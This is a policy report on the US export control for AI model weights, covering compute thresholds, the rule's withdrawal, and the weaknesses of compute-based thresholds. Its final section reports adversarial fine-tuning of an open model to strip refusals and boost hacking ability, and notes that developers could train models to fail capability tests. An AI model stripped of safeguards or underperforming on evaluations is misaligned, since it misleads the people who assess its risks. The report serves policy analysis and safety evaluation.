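The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the US export classification for model weights, ECCN 4E091, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI diffusion rule. BIS announced the rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Exporters had until May 15 to comply, but BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

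ECCN 4E091 covered only closed-weight models, based on how much computation went into training them, whatever they were for. The terms of export depended mainly on where the recipient had its headquarters. BIS's 2021 controls on hacking tools, by contrast, depend on what a developer built a product to do and who will receive it.

### How the entry defined a covered model

ECCN 4E091 covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS wrote "more than" 10^26 in parts of its introduction to the rule, but the binding text is the entry itself, which includes models trained with exactly 10^26 operations.

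The count covered all training, including later stages such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating the data. BIS's worked example used the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each piece of training data. The phrase "any subsequent training" seems to include reinforcement learning, although BIS did not mention it.

BIS added a rule for synthetic data, meaning text or other material that one model generates to train another. Without it, a developer could have moved much of the computation into a first model and left the second below the threshold. The extra counting began when more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model:

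- The developer had to add the operations spent on generating the data.
- If the weights of the data-generating model were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training that model.

Suppose a company trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, mostly on answers from its own unpublished model, which had taken 8 × 10^25. The rule counted both, for a total of at least 1.1 × 10^26, so the new model needed an export license, although the older one did not. If the data came instead from an open-weight model, the company counted the operations used to generate the data but not those used to train that model. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so 5 trillion tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters added only 10^24, and the total stayed far below the threshold. If several unpublished models supplied the data, only the training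 of the one that had used the most operations counted, and no operation was counted twice.

This provision was the closest BIS came to controlling distillation. It works for a company that distills its own models, because the company knows how much computation went into each. A company that distilled a competitor's model through an API would rarely know how much computation the competitor had used, so it could not calculate the total.

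BIS did not name any model that met the threshold. It called models trained with 10^26 operations the "next generation" and knew of no open-weight model trained with more than that. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest open models of the time, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. Developers of closed models seldom publish such figures, so there is no public list of which closed models qualified in January 2025. BIS's wording suggests that few, if any, of the models then in general use met the threshold.

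BIS deliberately set the threshold above existing models. Companies already stored the weights of smaller models around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable models, so BIS judged that controlling those weights "would be ineffective".

### The moving threshold

A fixed number would have become outdated as soon as someone published a strong enough model, because an adversary could then download that model and would have no reason to steal or divert a weaker closed one. BIS therefore let the threshold rise with the best open model. In effect, a closed model needed a license if:

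training operations ≥ the larger of 10^26 and N

N is the number of operations it would take to match the most advanced published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published training methods. BIS specified that N should not fall as methods improved. If a new open model raised N to 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer need a license. The definition of "published" does not depend on nationality, so a Chinese company could have loosened the US control by releasing a good enough model.

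To find out whether the exclusion applied, an exporter could rely on any guidance from BIS or any technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify the model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the press release for the rule, simplifies the exclusion, presenting it as covering closed models "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models". The entry itself compares numbers of operations, not the models' actual abilities. A wasteful developer might therefore use more than N operations and produce a model that is weaker than the best open one but still controlled. If a developer with better secret methods used fewer than N operations to produce a stronger model, that model would be exempt. The second case is more worrying, and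 BIS had reason to expect it, since it wrote that proprietary advances let closed developers get more capability from the same computing power.

### Open weights and their fine-tuned versions

The entry did not cover published weights. It also excluded private models derived from published weights, as long as the additional training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of N, whichever was higher. BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25 in its introduction, but the figure in the entry is binding. The entry's figure also makes more sense, because it is a quarter of 10^26.

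A developer who exceeded this allowance lost the exclusion, but needed a license only if the model also met the entry's main condition. For example, adding 3 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 4 × 10^25 gives a total of 7 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

The allowance was generous for anyone adapting a model for cyberattacks. Fine-tuning a model with 50 billion active parameters on one billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of what BIS allowed. A company could have turned an open model into a specialized attack model and exported it without coming near the limit that would have triggered ECCN 4E091, although the older entries on intrusion software might have applied.

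BIS gave several reasons for leaving open weights out of the control. The best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had trained them with less computing power. BIS also judged that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. Small research groups could study safety and build defenses, including against cyberattacks. Small companies could make products, such as translation software, that the leading developers lacked the expertise to make. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models for dangers.

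BIS also cited a July 30, 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency. In line with that report, BIS promised that the government would keep monitoring the risks of open models and consider what to do if those risks grew.

This promise fits poorly with the moving threshold. If open models became dangerous, officials would want to extend the control to them, which would take a new rule. In the meantime, the existing rule would lift the control on closed models of similar strength. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid pointless licensing, since an adversary could already download the open model. But the control depended on open models remaining weaker than closed ones, and BIS had no power under the rule to keep them weaker.

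### Where an exporter needed a license

The license requirement applied to every destination, but BIS created an exception, License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places. These were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The other 17 EU members were not on the list. BIS chose the 18 because their governments had measures against the diversion of advanced technology and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests.

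For weights, the headquarters mattered more than the place of storage:

| Headquarters of the recipient and its ultimate parent | Weights stored abroad, outside Macau and arms-embargoed countries | Weights stored in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | No license, if the facility met the security conditions | License needed |
| Not on the list | License needed, with a presumption of denial | License needed, with a presumption of denial |

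Under the rule, a US cloud company could keep a covered model in its own data center in India, but an Indian company could not receive the same model in Germany without a license, which BIS would probably refuse. BIS reasoned that even one diversion could be permanent, and gave the example of a terrorist group that obtained the weights and gained lasting access to everything the model could do.

The rule interfered less with developers' own staff. BIS exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees of any nationality at companies based in the listed countries. A US laboratory could let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights without getting a license under the new worldwide requirement. This spared companies the trouble Google had foreseen in the 2015 draft on hacking tools, but it left them responsible for guarding against theft by insiders.

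BIS placed no new restrictions on API access. It saw this as a strength of the design, because people everywhere could benefit from the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. A hacker in any country could therefore still use a covered model through an API, unless the provider noticed and blocked the attempt.

### Security conditions for weights stored abroad

The exception had detailed conditions. AGORA's copy of the rule includes the guidelines. BIS wrote them mainly for large data centers that wanted advance approval to import chips, but three paragraphs also applied to weights.

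The first of these set the general level of protection. A facility had to meet controls consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for unclassified cloud services, and treat advanced weights as information whose loss would do serious harm. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. The core server areas could have no windows, and the site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

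The second required the company to store the weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used. The company also had to review every interface that could give access to the weights, work out the rate at which each needed to send data for its legitimate purpose, and cap its output at that rate. If the weights could still leak through an interface within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API.

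The six-month test is strict, because sending the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model over six months takes only about one megabit per second, far less than an ordinary home connection provides. Almost any useful connection to the machines would therefore have had to go through a restricted API. A thief who wanted only the quantized version would need a quarter of that rate.

The last paragraph required companies to vet people who could enter the data center unescorted, exclude those who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country, and run a program to detect insider threats.

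These requirements addressed the danger of leaks more directly than a license alone can. But exporters had until January 15, 2026, to meet them, eight months after the license requirement was to begin. And because they were conditions for sending weights abroad, a developer that kept its only copy in California did not have to meet them under this exception, even though a foreign intelligence service could steal the model there just as well.

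### Weights trained abroad, cloud providers and chips

A company outside the United States could have avoided the control by training its model abroad, so BIS extended US jurisdiction with a foreign direct product rule. Weights that met the definition in ECCN 4E091 fell under the EAR wherever they came from, if the developer had trained them on advanced chips or servers subject to US controls. BIS reasoned that nobody could reach 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. Later fine-tuning or quantization on other hardware did not remove the weights from US jurisdiction.

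A French company that trained a covered model on such chips in Paris could have shared it with a Japanese company under the exception, but would have needed the US government's permission to share it with a Brazilian one.

The rule's legal reach was wider than its practical effect. A Chinese company that trained a covered model on US-controlled chips in China would also have fallen under the rule, but the license requirement applied only to exports, reexports and transfers. The company would not have needed a license to keep the weights and use them itself, and publishing them would have removed them from the scope of the control.

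BIS also worried that a foreign group could set up a US subsidiary, rent computers from a US cloud company and train a model in the United States. The finished weights would still be in the country when the cloud company handed them over, but the subsidiary could then send them to its parent within hours. BIS dealt with this through a "red flag", a warning sign that an exporter is supposed to look into before going ahead. Any provider helping to train a covered model for a company based outside the listed countries should ask whether the customer meant to export it. If so, the provider should apply for a license or tell the customer to. A provider that ignored the warning risked a charge of aiding a violation, but an honest provider still had to rely on the customer's answer.

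Most of the rule concerned chips, and BIS designed the chip and weight controls to support each other. A state that was denied an advanced model's weights could try to train its own model, which takes thousands of advanced chips. BIS therefore required licenses for those chips worldwide, exempted companies in the same listed countries, and capped the quantity that could go to most other countries. For foreign data center companies with advance approval, it set the caps about 12 months behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need. Recipients of chips under the exception also had to promise not to let companies based outside the listed countries rent them to train covered models, unless BIS agreed.

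### The same model sent to Germany and China, and published

Suppose a US developer trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025, when the threshold was 10^26 and the best open model was still far behind.

If the developer wanted to run the model in a German data center belonging to a US or German company, it could send the weights there without a license once the facility met the security conditions. Customers in Germany and elsewhere could then use the model through an API. If the data center belonged to a subsidiary of an Indian company, the exception would not apply. The developer would have to apply for a license, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial.

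To send the weights to a Chinese company in Shanghai, the developer would need a license and would almost certainly not get one. The developer would also need a license to send them to its own data center there, because the exception would not cover it. It is slightly unclear how BIS would have treated that application. BIS wrote in the rule's introduction that it would presume denial for every destination off the list, but the regulation ties the presumption to the recipient's headquarters, which here would be in the United States. The rule would still allow the developer to serve users in China from a data center elsewhere.

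If the developer posted the weights of a model of the same size for anyone to download, it would need no license, and a military laboratory in China could have a copy the same day. BIS had included a clause stating that nothing in its data center guidelines should prevent "intentional publication" of weights. The release might also raise the threshold for closed models. If officials found that matching the model would take 2 × 10^26 operations with the best published methods, every closed model trained with less than that could be exported without a license.

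The second and third cases differ sharply, but the difference would have been largely hypothetical in January 2025, because nobody was known to have published a model that large. A developer that had spent heavily on a covered model also had a strong commercial reason to keep it closed. The rule relied on that reason, since nothing in it stopped a developer from publishing a covered model.

### How much weight BIS gave to cyberattack

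Cyberattack was one of several dangers BIS cited, and BIS explained at least one of the others better. It took its list from the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment of February 2024. The list is, in order, advanced military and intelligence uses, weapons of mass destruction, "powerful offensive cyber operations", and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. The press release put cyber operations between chemical or biological weapons and human rights abuses.

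BIS explained the other security concerns in more detail. On weapons of mass destruction, it described how a model trained on chemical or biological data might give non-experts protocols and help with troubleshooting, and it cited a Department of Homeland Security report. On military use, it could draw on the case it had been making for its chip controls since 2022, which covered planning, logistics, radar, signals intelligence and electronic warfare. It gave no comparable account of how a model would help an attacker break into a network.

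BIS argued briefly that someone with access to a model's weights could more easily remove its safeguards against helping with "cyber weapons", and might then build "AI agents capable of conducting advanced cyberattacks". This argument is plausible and explains why BIS treated weights differently from API access. However, it shows only that holding the weights makes misuse easier, not that a model trained with 10^26 operations would be much better at cyberattack than one trained with half as many.

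BIS based the threshold on research showing that a model's general performance tends to improve with training compute if its architecture stays the same. It called compute a "reasonable proxy" and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It also reported that technical experts across the government agreed that models trained with 10^26 operations would significantly lower the barriers to threatening activities, but it cited no cyber test, incident or measurement to support this.

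The licensing terms were not specific to cyber capability either. BIS listed regional stability and anti-terrorism as the reasons for control, and planned to judge applications by the risk of diversion and the recipient's security. Exporters did not have to test whether a model could find or exploit software flaws. A covered model built to predict the weather would have needed the same license as a covered model that wrote exploits. A smaller model would not have needed a license under ECCN 4E091, even if it wrote exploits well.

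## May 2025: the withdrawal of the rule and the objections to a compute threshold

BIS ended the AI diffusion rule in two steps. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, stayed legally in effect but unenforced for 18 months, until an interim final rule removed it on November 19, 2026.

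### What was in force between the two steps

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, instructed enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and the department promised a replacement. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes three guidance documents that BIS issued at the same time. One warned against using Huawei's Ascend chips, and another listed warning signs of chip smuggling. Under the third, companies might need a license to help train AI models for firms based in China or another arms-embargoed country if they knew the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. None of the three dealt with sending a finished model abroad.

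The older controls on AI chips were unaffected, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out. No older entry specifically covered model weights. The general restrictions on prohibited end users and end uses still applied, but otherwise a developer could send a closed model of any size to most countries without expecting BIS to object.

National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* says the withdrawal also seemed to reopen a gap in the controls on cloud computing, because BIS's warning to cloud companies about training covered models for Chinese customers depended on ECCN 4E091.

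In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May announcement was a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. Commerce replied that the announcement was only a first step toward repeal and a matter of internal enforcement discretion. In its decision of May 12, 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, GAO agreed that the repeal was unfinished but found that a blanket refusal to enforce changed companies' rights and obligations, so it counted as a rule. GAO also noted that the diffusion rule "remains legally in effect" and cited the license requirement for weights as part of the regulations as of April 2026.

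The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking transactions against the rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case. The firm also mentioned General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in an item after an unlawful export and could in principle have applied to a foreign company that received or copied the weights. The risk was probably small, since companies could cite the department's announcement.

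BIS had tried earlier to change the text. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), it sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it in March. The regulatory agenda had described the final rule as rescinding "portions" of the diffusion rule, with a more streamlined framework to follow.

The repeal finally came in a rule on foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule removed ECCN 4E091 but kept some of the chip provisions, including the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over certain foreign-made chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes controls on chips and servers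 but does not mention weights.

### How far the two sides argued about weights

The Trump administration gave three main reasons for dropping the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged US diplomatic relations. The diplomatic complaint concerned the middle tier, which included Portugal, Switzerland and Israel. Countries in this tier were neither on the list of 18 favored places nor under a US arms embargo.

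These reasons apply to the whole rule. The companies that welcomed its withdrawal spoke mostly about the market for chips and AI services. The chipmaker Nvidia expected new jobs and a smaller trade deficit. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" seemed the right approach, though with some guardrails.

The rule's defenders also said little about weights. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), submitted two weeks before the withdrawal, urged the government to keep the rule and strengthen it. Anthropic argued that a worldwide license requirement was needed because Chinese buyers used shell companies in third countries, and that any pause would give those buyers time to stockpile chips. To address the diplomatic objection, it proposed letting middle-tier countries with good security move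 to a higher tier and buy more chips.

Anthropic asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights" in a single clause of a comment many pages long. The comment's three detailed recommendations concern the country tiers, the size of chip orders that need no license, and funding for enforcement. Anthropic also had less to lose from the rule than some critics, since it sells access to closed models through an API, which the rule did not restrict.

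A few critics addressed weights. An essay on the website From the New World argued that US companies could not adapt their models to users in Nairobi, Jakarta or Bogotá if they could not send weights or enough hardware there, and that Chinese companies would take those markets. This is partly right, but a US company could still have run a covered model in its own secure data center in Kenya, within the limits on chips. The essay supported the exemption for open models.

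*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the same exemption would give middle-tier countries a reason to turn to open models, and that China could present itself as the patron of open-source development. If so, the control would have kept some closed US models out of those countries while encouraging them to use models that no export rule covered.

Countries in the middle tier would have faced stricter terms for weights than for chips, which companies there could have bought up to a limit. This difference probably drew little attention because few models, if any, met the threshold in early 2025, while chip sales were already worth billions of dollars.

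Cyberattack was not prominent in the arguments for withdrawal, but the government remained concerned about it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still listed "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption" among the dangers of advanced models. The same document removed the control on model weights, but in it the agency gave these dangers as a reason to limit the computing power for training and running such models.

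### What 10^26 operations can indicate

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since repealed, also used a compute threshold as a proxy for capability, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* by the law firm Jenner & Block. The argument for this proxy is that models improve consistently with more training compute, a pattern known as scaling laws, which Anthropic says has characterized AI development for a decade.

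The original scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text. Better prediction usually brings better programming, which helps with finding and exploiting flaws, but the laws do not specify how many training operations a model needs before it can break into a bank's systems. Developers also differ in efficiency. Anthropic quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, as saying that Chinese laboratories could need up to four times as much computing power to match American ones. At the upper end of that estimate, a Chinese model trained with 10^26 operations would be about as capable as an American one trained with 2.5 × 10^25, which the rule did not cover.

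### The same ability for less training

The number of operations needed for a given ability also falls over time, as researchers find better architectures, cleaner data and more efficient training methods. This is called algorithmic progress. If the requirement halves every *h* months, then after *t* months:

operations needed = original operations × (1/2)^(t/h)

Suppose that a model needs 10^26 operations to reach some level of skill at writing exploits, and that the requirement halves every eight months. Two years contain three such periods, so a new model would need one-eighth as many operations, or 1.25 × 10^25. The eight-month figure is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it:

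| Halving time | Operations needed after one year | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 12 months | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed threshold would begin to miss models as capable as those it originally covered within a year of being set. BIS would have had to lower it regularly to keep covering such models. The diffusion rule's threshold could only go up, so it did not address closed models that became dangerous with less training compute.

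A drawback of lowering the threshold is that more companies could afford to exceed it. Steptoe estimated that the computing for 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. At the same prices, one-eighth as many operations would cost less than $9 million, and cheaper chips would reduce that further.

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research institute RAND, concludes that controls can weaken even when policy stays the same. In the study's economic model, actors compare the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it, so more of them find it worthwhile as the cost falls. Export controls temporarily raise the cost, which delays this spread. Sytsma recommends using the delay to build defenses and to control the other inputs that turn a capability into harm.

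This is a stylized model rather than a measurement, but its reasoning applies well to AI weights. The second recommendation is harder to follow for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because a cyberattacker needs few scarce materials beyond computers and a way into the target. Repairing vulnerable software faster is probably the better use of the time.

### Ability added after training

ECCN 4E091 did not count the operations used to run a model, although a model often does better when it works longer on a problem. A user can let the model reason at length before answering, or have it try a task many times and keep the best result.

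Repeated attempts suit hacking because an attacker can usually check at once whether an exploit works. If a model succeeds in 5 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, 60 of them give a 95 percent chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

Suppose the model has 50 billion active parameters and produces 100,000 tokens per attempt. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the 60 attempts take about 6 × 10^17 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the threshold. Attempts are rarely independent, and a model that lacks some necessary knowledge may fail every time. But the calculation illustrates how little compute a user needs to turn an unreliable ability into a fairly reliable one.

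A high compute threshold also excludes small specialized models. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the threshold. Such a model will probably not find the hardest flaws in a modern operating system. It might still write convincing phishing emails or adapt a known exploit, and further training on one kind of task could improve it with little additional compute. Many attacks need nothing more advanced, so the threshold can at best identify models that help with the difficult steps.

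A model's capability also depends on the tools around it. A scaffold can give it a debugger, a program for reading compiled code and a test machine for trying each exploit. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues more generally that researchers can drive progress by building systems around models that others have already trained. It cites the many new prompting techniques that improve performance on particular tasks. Such tools and techniques don't add to the training operations that an exporter would count.

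These objections mean that 10^26 operations is a poor dividing line between models that can substantially help an attacker and models that cannot. Training compute still matters, because the same scaffold usually achieves more with a stronger model and needs fewer attempts.

### The case for a compute threshold

A developer can estimate training compute in advance, so it can find out whether a license requirement will apply before paying for the training run. If it has 30,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, it will reach 10^26 operations in about 96 days. Officials can compare the developer's figure with its chip purchases and cloud bills without needing the model itself.

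The threshold is also hard for frontier developers to evade. A developer could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and lose almost nothing in quality, but it would soon fall behind if it stayed there. Anthropic cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that American laboratories were increasing their training compute fivefold each year. At that pace, a company that stayed just below the threshold would have about one twenty-fifth of its rivals' training compute after two years. Better algorithms would help it, but its rivals could use most of them too. A company that wants only a good hacking model and does not need to lead the field could evade the threshold more easily.

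A compute threshold is in principle easy to revise because BIS can change it in its own regulations, whereas the Wassenaar members took four years to agree on exclusions for security researchers. However, BIS took 18 months to remove a rule it had already decided to abandon. If the number of operations needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it would fall by almost four-fifths in that time.

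### Thresholds based on tested capability

The main alternative to a compute threshold is to test what a model can do and control it if it passes a set level, such as breaking into a well-defended practice network without help. Because this measures the danger directly, it would cover a small, efficient model that is good at hacking and exempt a large one that isn't.

In July 2026, during a dispute over open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement published by the company that "rigorous pre-release testing" should settle whether broad access helps attackers or defenders more. He wanted this testing to be mandatory for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A 2026 executive order on AI security instead relies on developers to submit models voluntarily,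 according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*.

Testing a model's capabilities is harder to build into export law than counting the operations used to train it. Testing can begin only once the model exists, and the result depends on the testers' skill, their tools and how long they let the model run. If the model fails at an attack, the testers may simply not have tried hard enough. A developer that wants to avoid a license also has a reason to test poorly, or to train the model to refuse the test tasks, and a recipient of the weights could later undo that training.

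Test results can also become outdated. Suppose a model scores below the limit in January, and its developer lawfully sends the weights to a company in Brazil. In June someone publishes a better scaffold, and the same weights now score above the limit. A license requirement could apply to the next transfer but would not bring back the copy in Brazil. A compute count would not become outdated in this way, but it would not have reflected the new danger either.

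Officials can avoid both kinds of threshold by naming particular models. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Commerce did this in June 2026, when it told Anthropic that two of its models needed export licenses. Naming models is quick, but other developers cannot predict whether their own models will be named.

A compute threshold and capability testing probably work better together. Regulators can use training compute to decide which models might be "sufficiently capable" to require testing, before anyone has run an evaluation. The test results could then determine whether a model needs a license. Regulators would have to set the threshold well below 10^26 and add other triggers, such as training aimed at cyberattack, or the small specialized models would escape testing too.

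## Since August 2025: testing open-weight models by fine-tuning them for cyberattack

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so testing only the released version understates what a hostile user could do with it. In August 2025 the US company OpenAI tried to measure the difference. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, it trained a copy of the larger model to be as good at hacking as possible. This kind of test, called adversarial fine-tuning, estimates the worst case. It is one form of the capability testing that regulators could use alongside a compute threshold.

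### What a test of the released model misses

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report OpenAI's results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They criticize earlier developers of open models for using how often the released version refuses unsafe requests to estimate harm.

Refusal rates differ widely. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, found that the leading open-weight model gave a violating answer to 44 percent of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16 percent. But refusals are a weak safeguard once the weights are public. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. This cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities.

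An attacker can also train the model to be better at hacking. Removing refusals only gives access to abilities the model already has, whereas training on hacking tasks may add new ones.

According to Tse and colleagues, standard tests of a model's answers can only establish a lower bound on the worst case. Adversarial fine-tuning raises that bound, but it is still a lower bound, because someone with better data or methods might get more capability from the same weights.

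### How OpenAI trained and tested gpt-oss

OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI did the training with the same reinforcement learning system it uses for its own reasoning models, and few attackers could match that system.

The training tasks were 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player attacks a deliberately vulnerable program to recover a hidden piece of text. They covered areas such as cryptography, reverse engineering and web applications, and most came from the high school and college levels of public competitions. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions.

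OpenAI then tested the model on professional-level challenges that it had kept out of the training, and on five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where the model has to chain several steps. In one range, the model had to break into an online shop's database and reuse stolen credentials to reach other machines.

For each challenge, OpenAI recorded 16 attempts and reported the chance that at least one of 12 chosen at random would succeed. This measure is generous, which suits a worst-case estimate because attackers can often retry. If exactly one of the 16 attempts works, a random 12 will include it 75 percent of the time, so the model scores 75 percent on a challenge it solves in about 6 percent of attempts.

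The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 well below "High", the level of cyber capability at which the company requires stronger safeguards. On the ranges, every model scored 0 percent without hints.

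None of the other methods OpenAI tried added more than four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75 percent on the professional set. They thought a well-resourced group might manage this when searching source code on its own machines, but that so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

The researchers attribute the small gain partly to the fact that gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests, so removing refusals could not help. Browsing also did not help much, and the model did not try it in 74 percent of cases. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon or misjudging how long a command would run. A less reassuring explanation is that the training was too limited. The researchers acknowledge that their dataset was fairly small and had no examples of real zero-day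 flaws.

In biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of capability. In cybersecurity, it compared gpt-oss only with o3.

Later figures suggest that gpt-oss was better at hacking than at least one of the Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, reported in December 2025 that the unmodified gpt-oss solved 49.5 percent of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, compared with 35.5 percent for DeepSeek R1-0528. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on real web applications, gpt-oss scored 42.2 percent and R1-0528 scored 36 percent.

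OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High capability level in either field. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. For hacking, the evidence was mainly that the model was not very capable in absolute terms, since OpenAI had not measured what rival open models could already do.

### The outside reviewers' criticism

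Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations. Agarwal and colleagues write that OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and counted eight as implemented, including five of its six urgent ones. Its main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically and has internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, which it did not share. Outsiders therefore can't tell what score would have stopped the release, although they can see that the fine-tuned model scored below o3.

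In its review, METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make in 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask whether publishing the weights was wise. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, although METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR also pointed out a risk that OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker don't cover. A company with more money than that attacker could retrain the model extensively for legitimate purposes and publish the new weights, which attackers could then use as a starting point. METR's example was a biology start-up, but a security company could create the same risk by publishing a model it had retrained for penetration testing.

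### Tests of open-weight models since gpt-oss

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists gpt-oss as the only known frontier open-weight model with reported pre-release tests of this kind. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues called such tests a necessary step before publishing weights, in a framework that comes partly from the Chinese developer Z.AI. But when Z.AI released its model GLM-5.2 that June, it reported no results of its own for cyber capability or safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

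Government institutes have tested other open models, mostly as released. In 2025, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models for the first time and found that they trailed the best US models most on software engineering and cyber tasks. It then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and later DeepSeek V4 Pro, publishing the V4 Pro results in May (CAISI, 2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with older closed models. The two institutes also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

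| Evaluation | Model | Cyber results | Fine-tuned for hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Professional challenges: 3 points below o3. Ranges: 0% without hints | Yes |
| CAISI, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench: 40% (GPT-5: 73.5%) | None mentioned |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond: 32% (GPT-5.5: 71%) | None mentioned |
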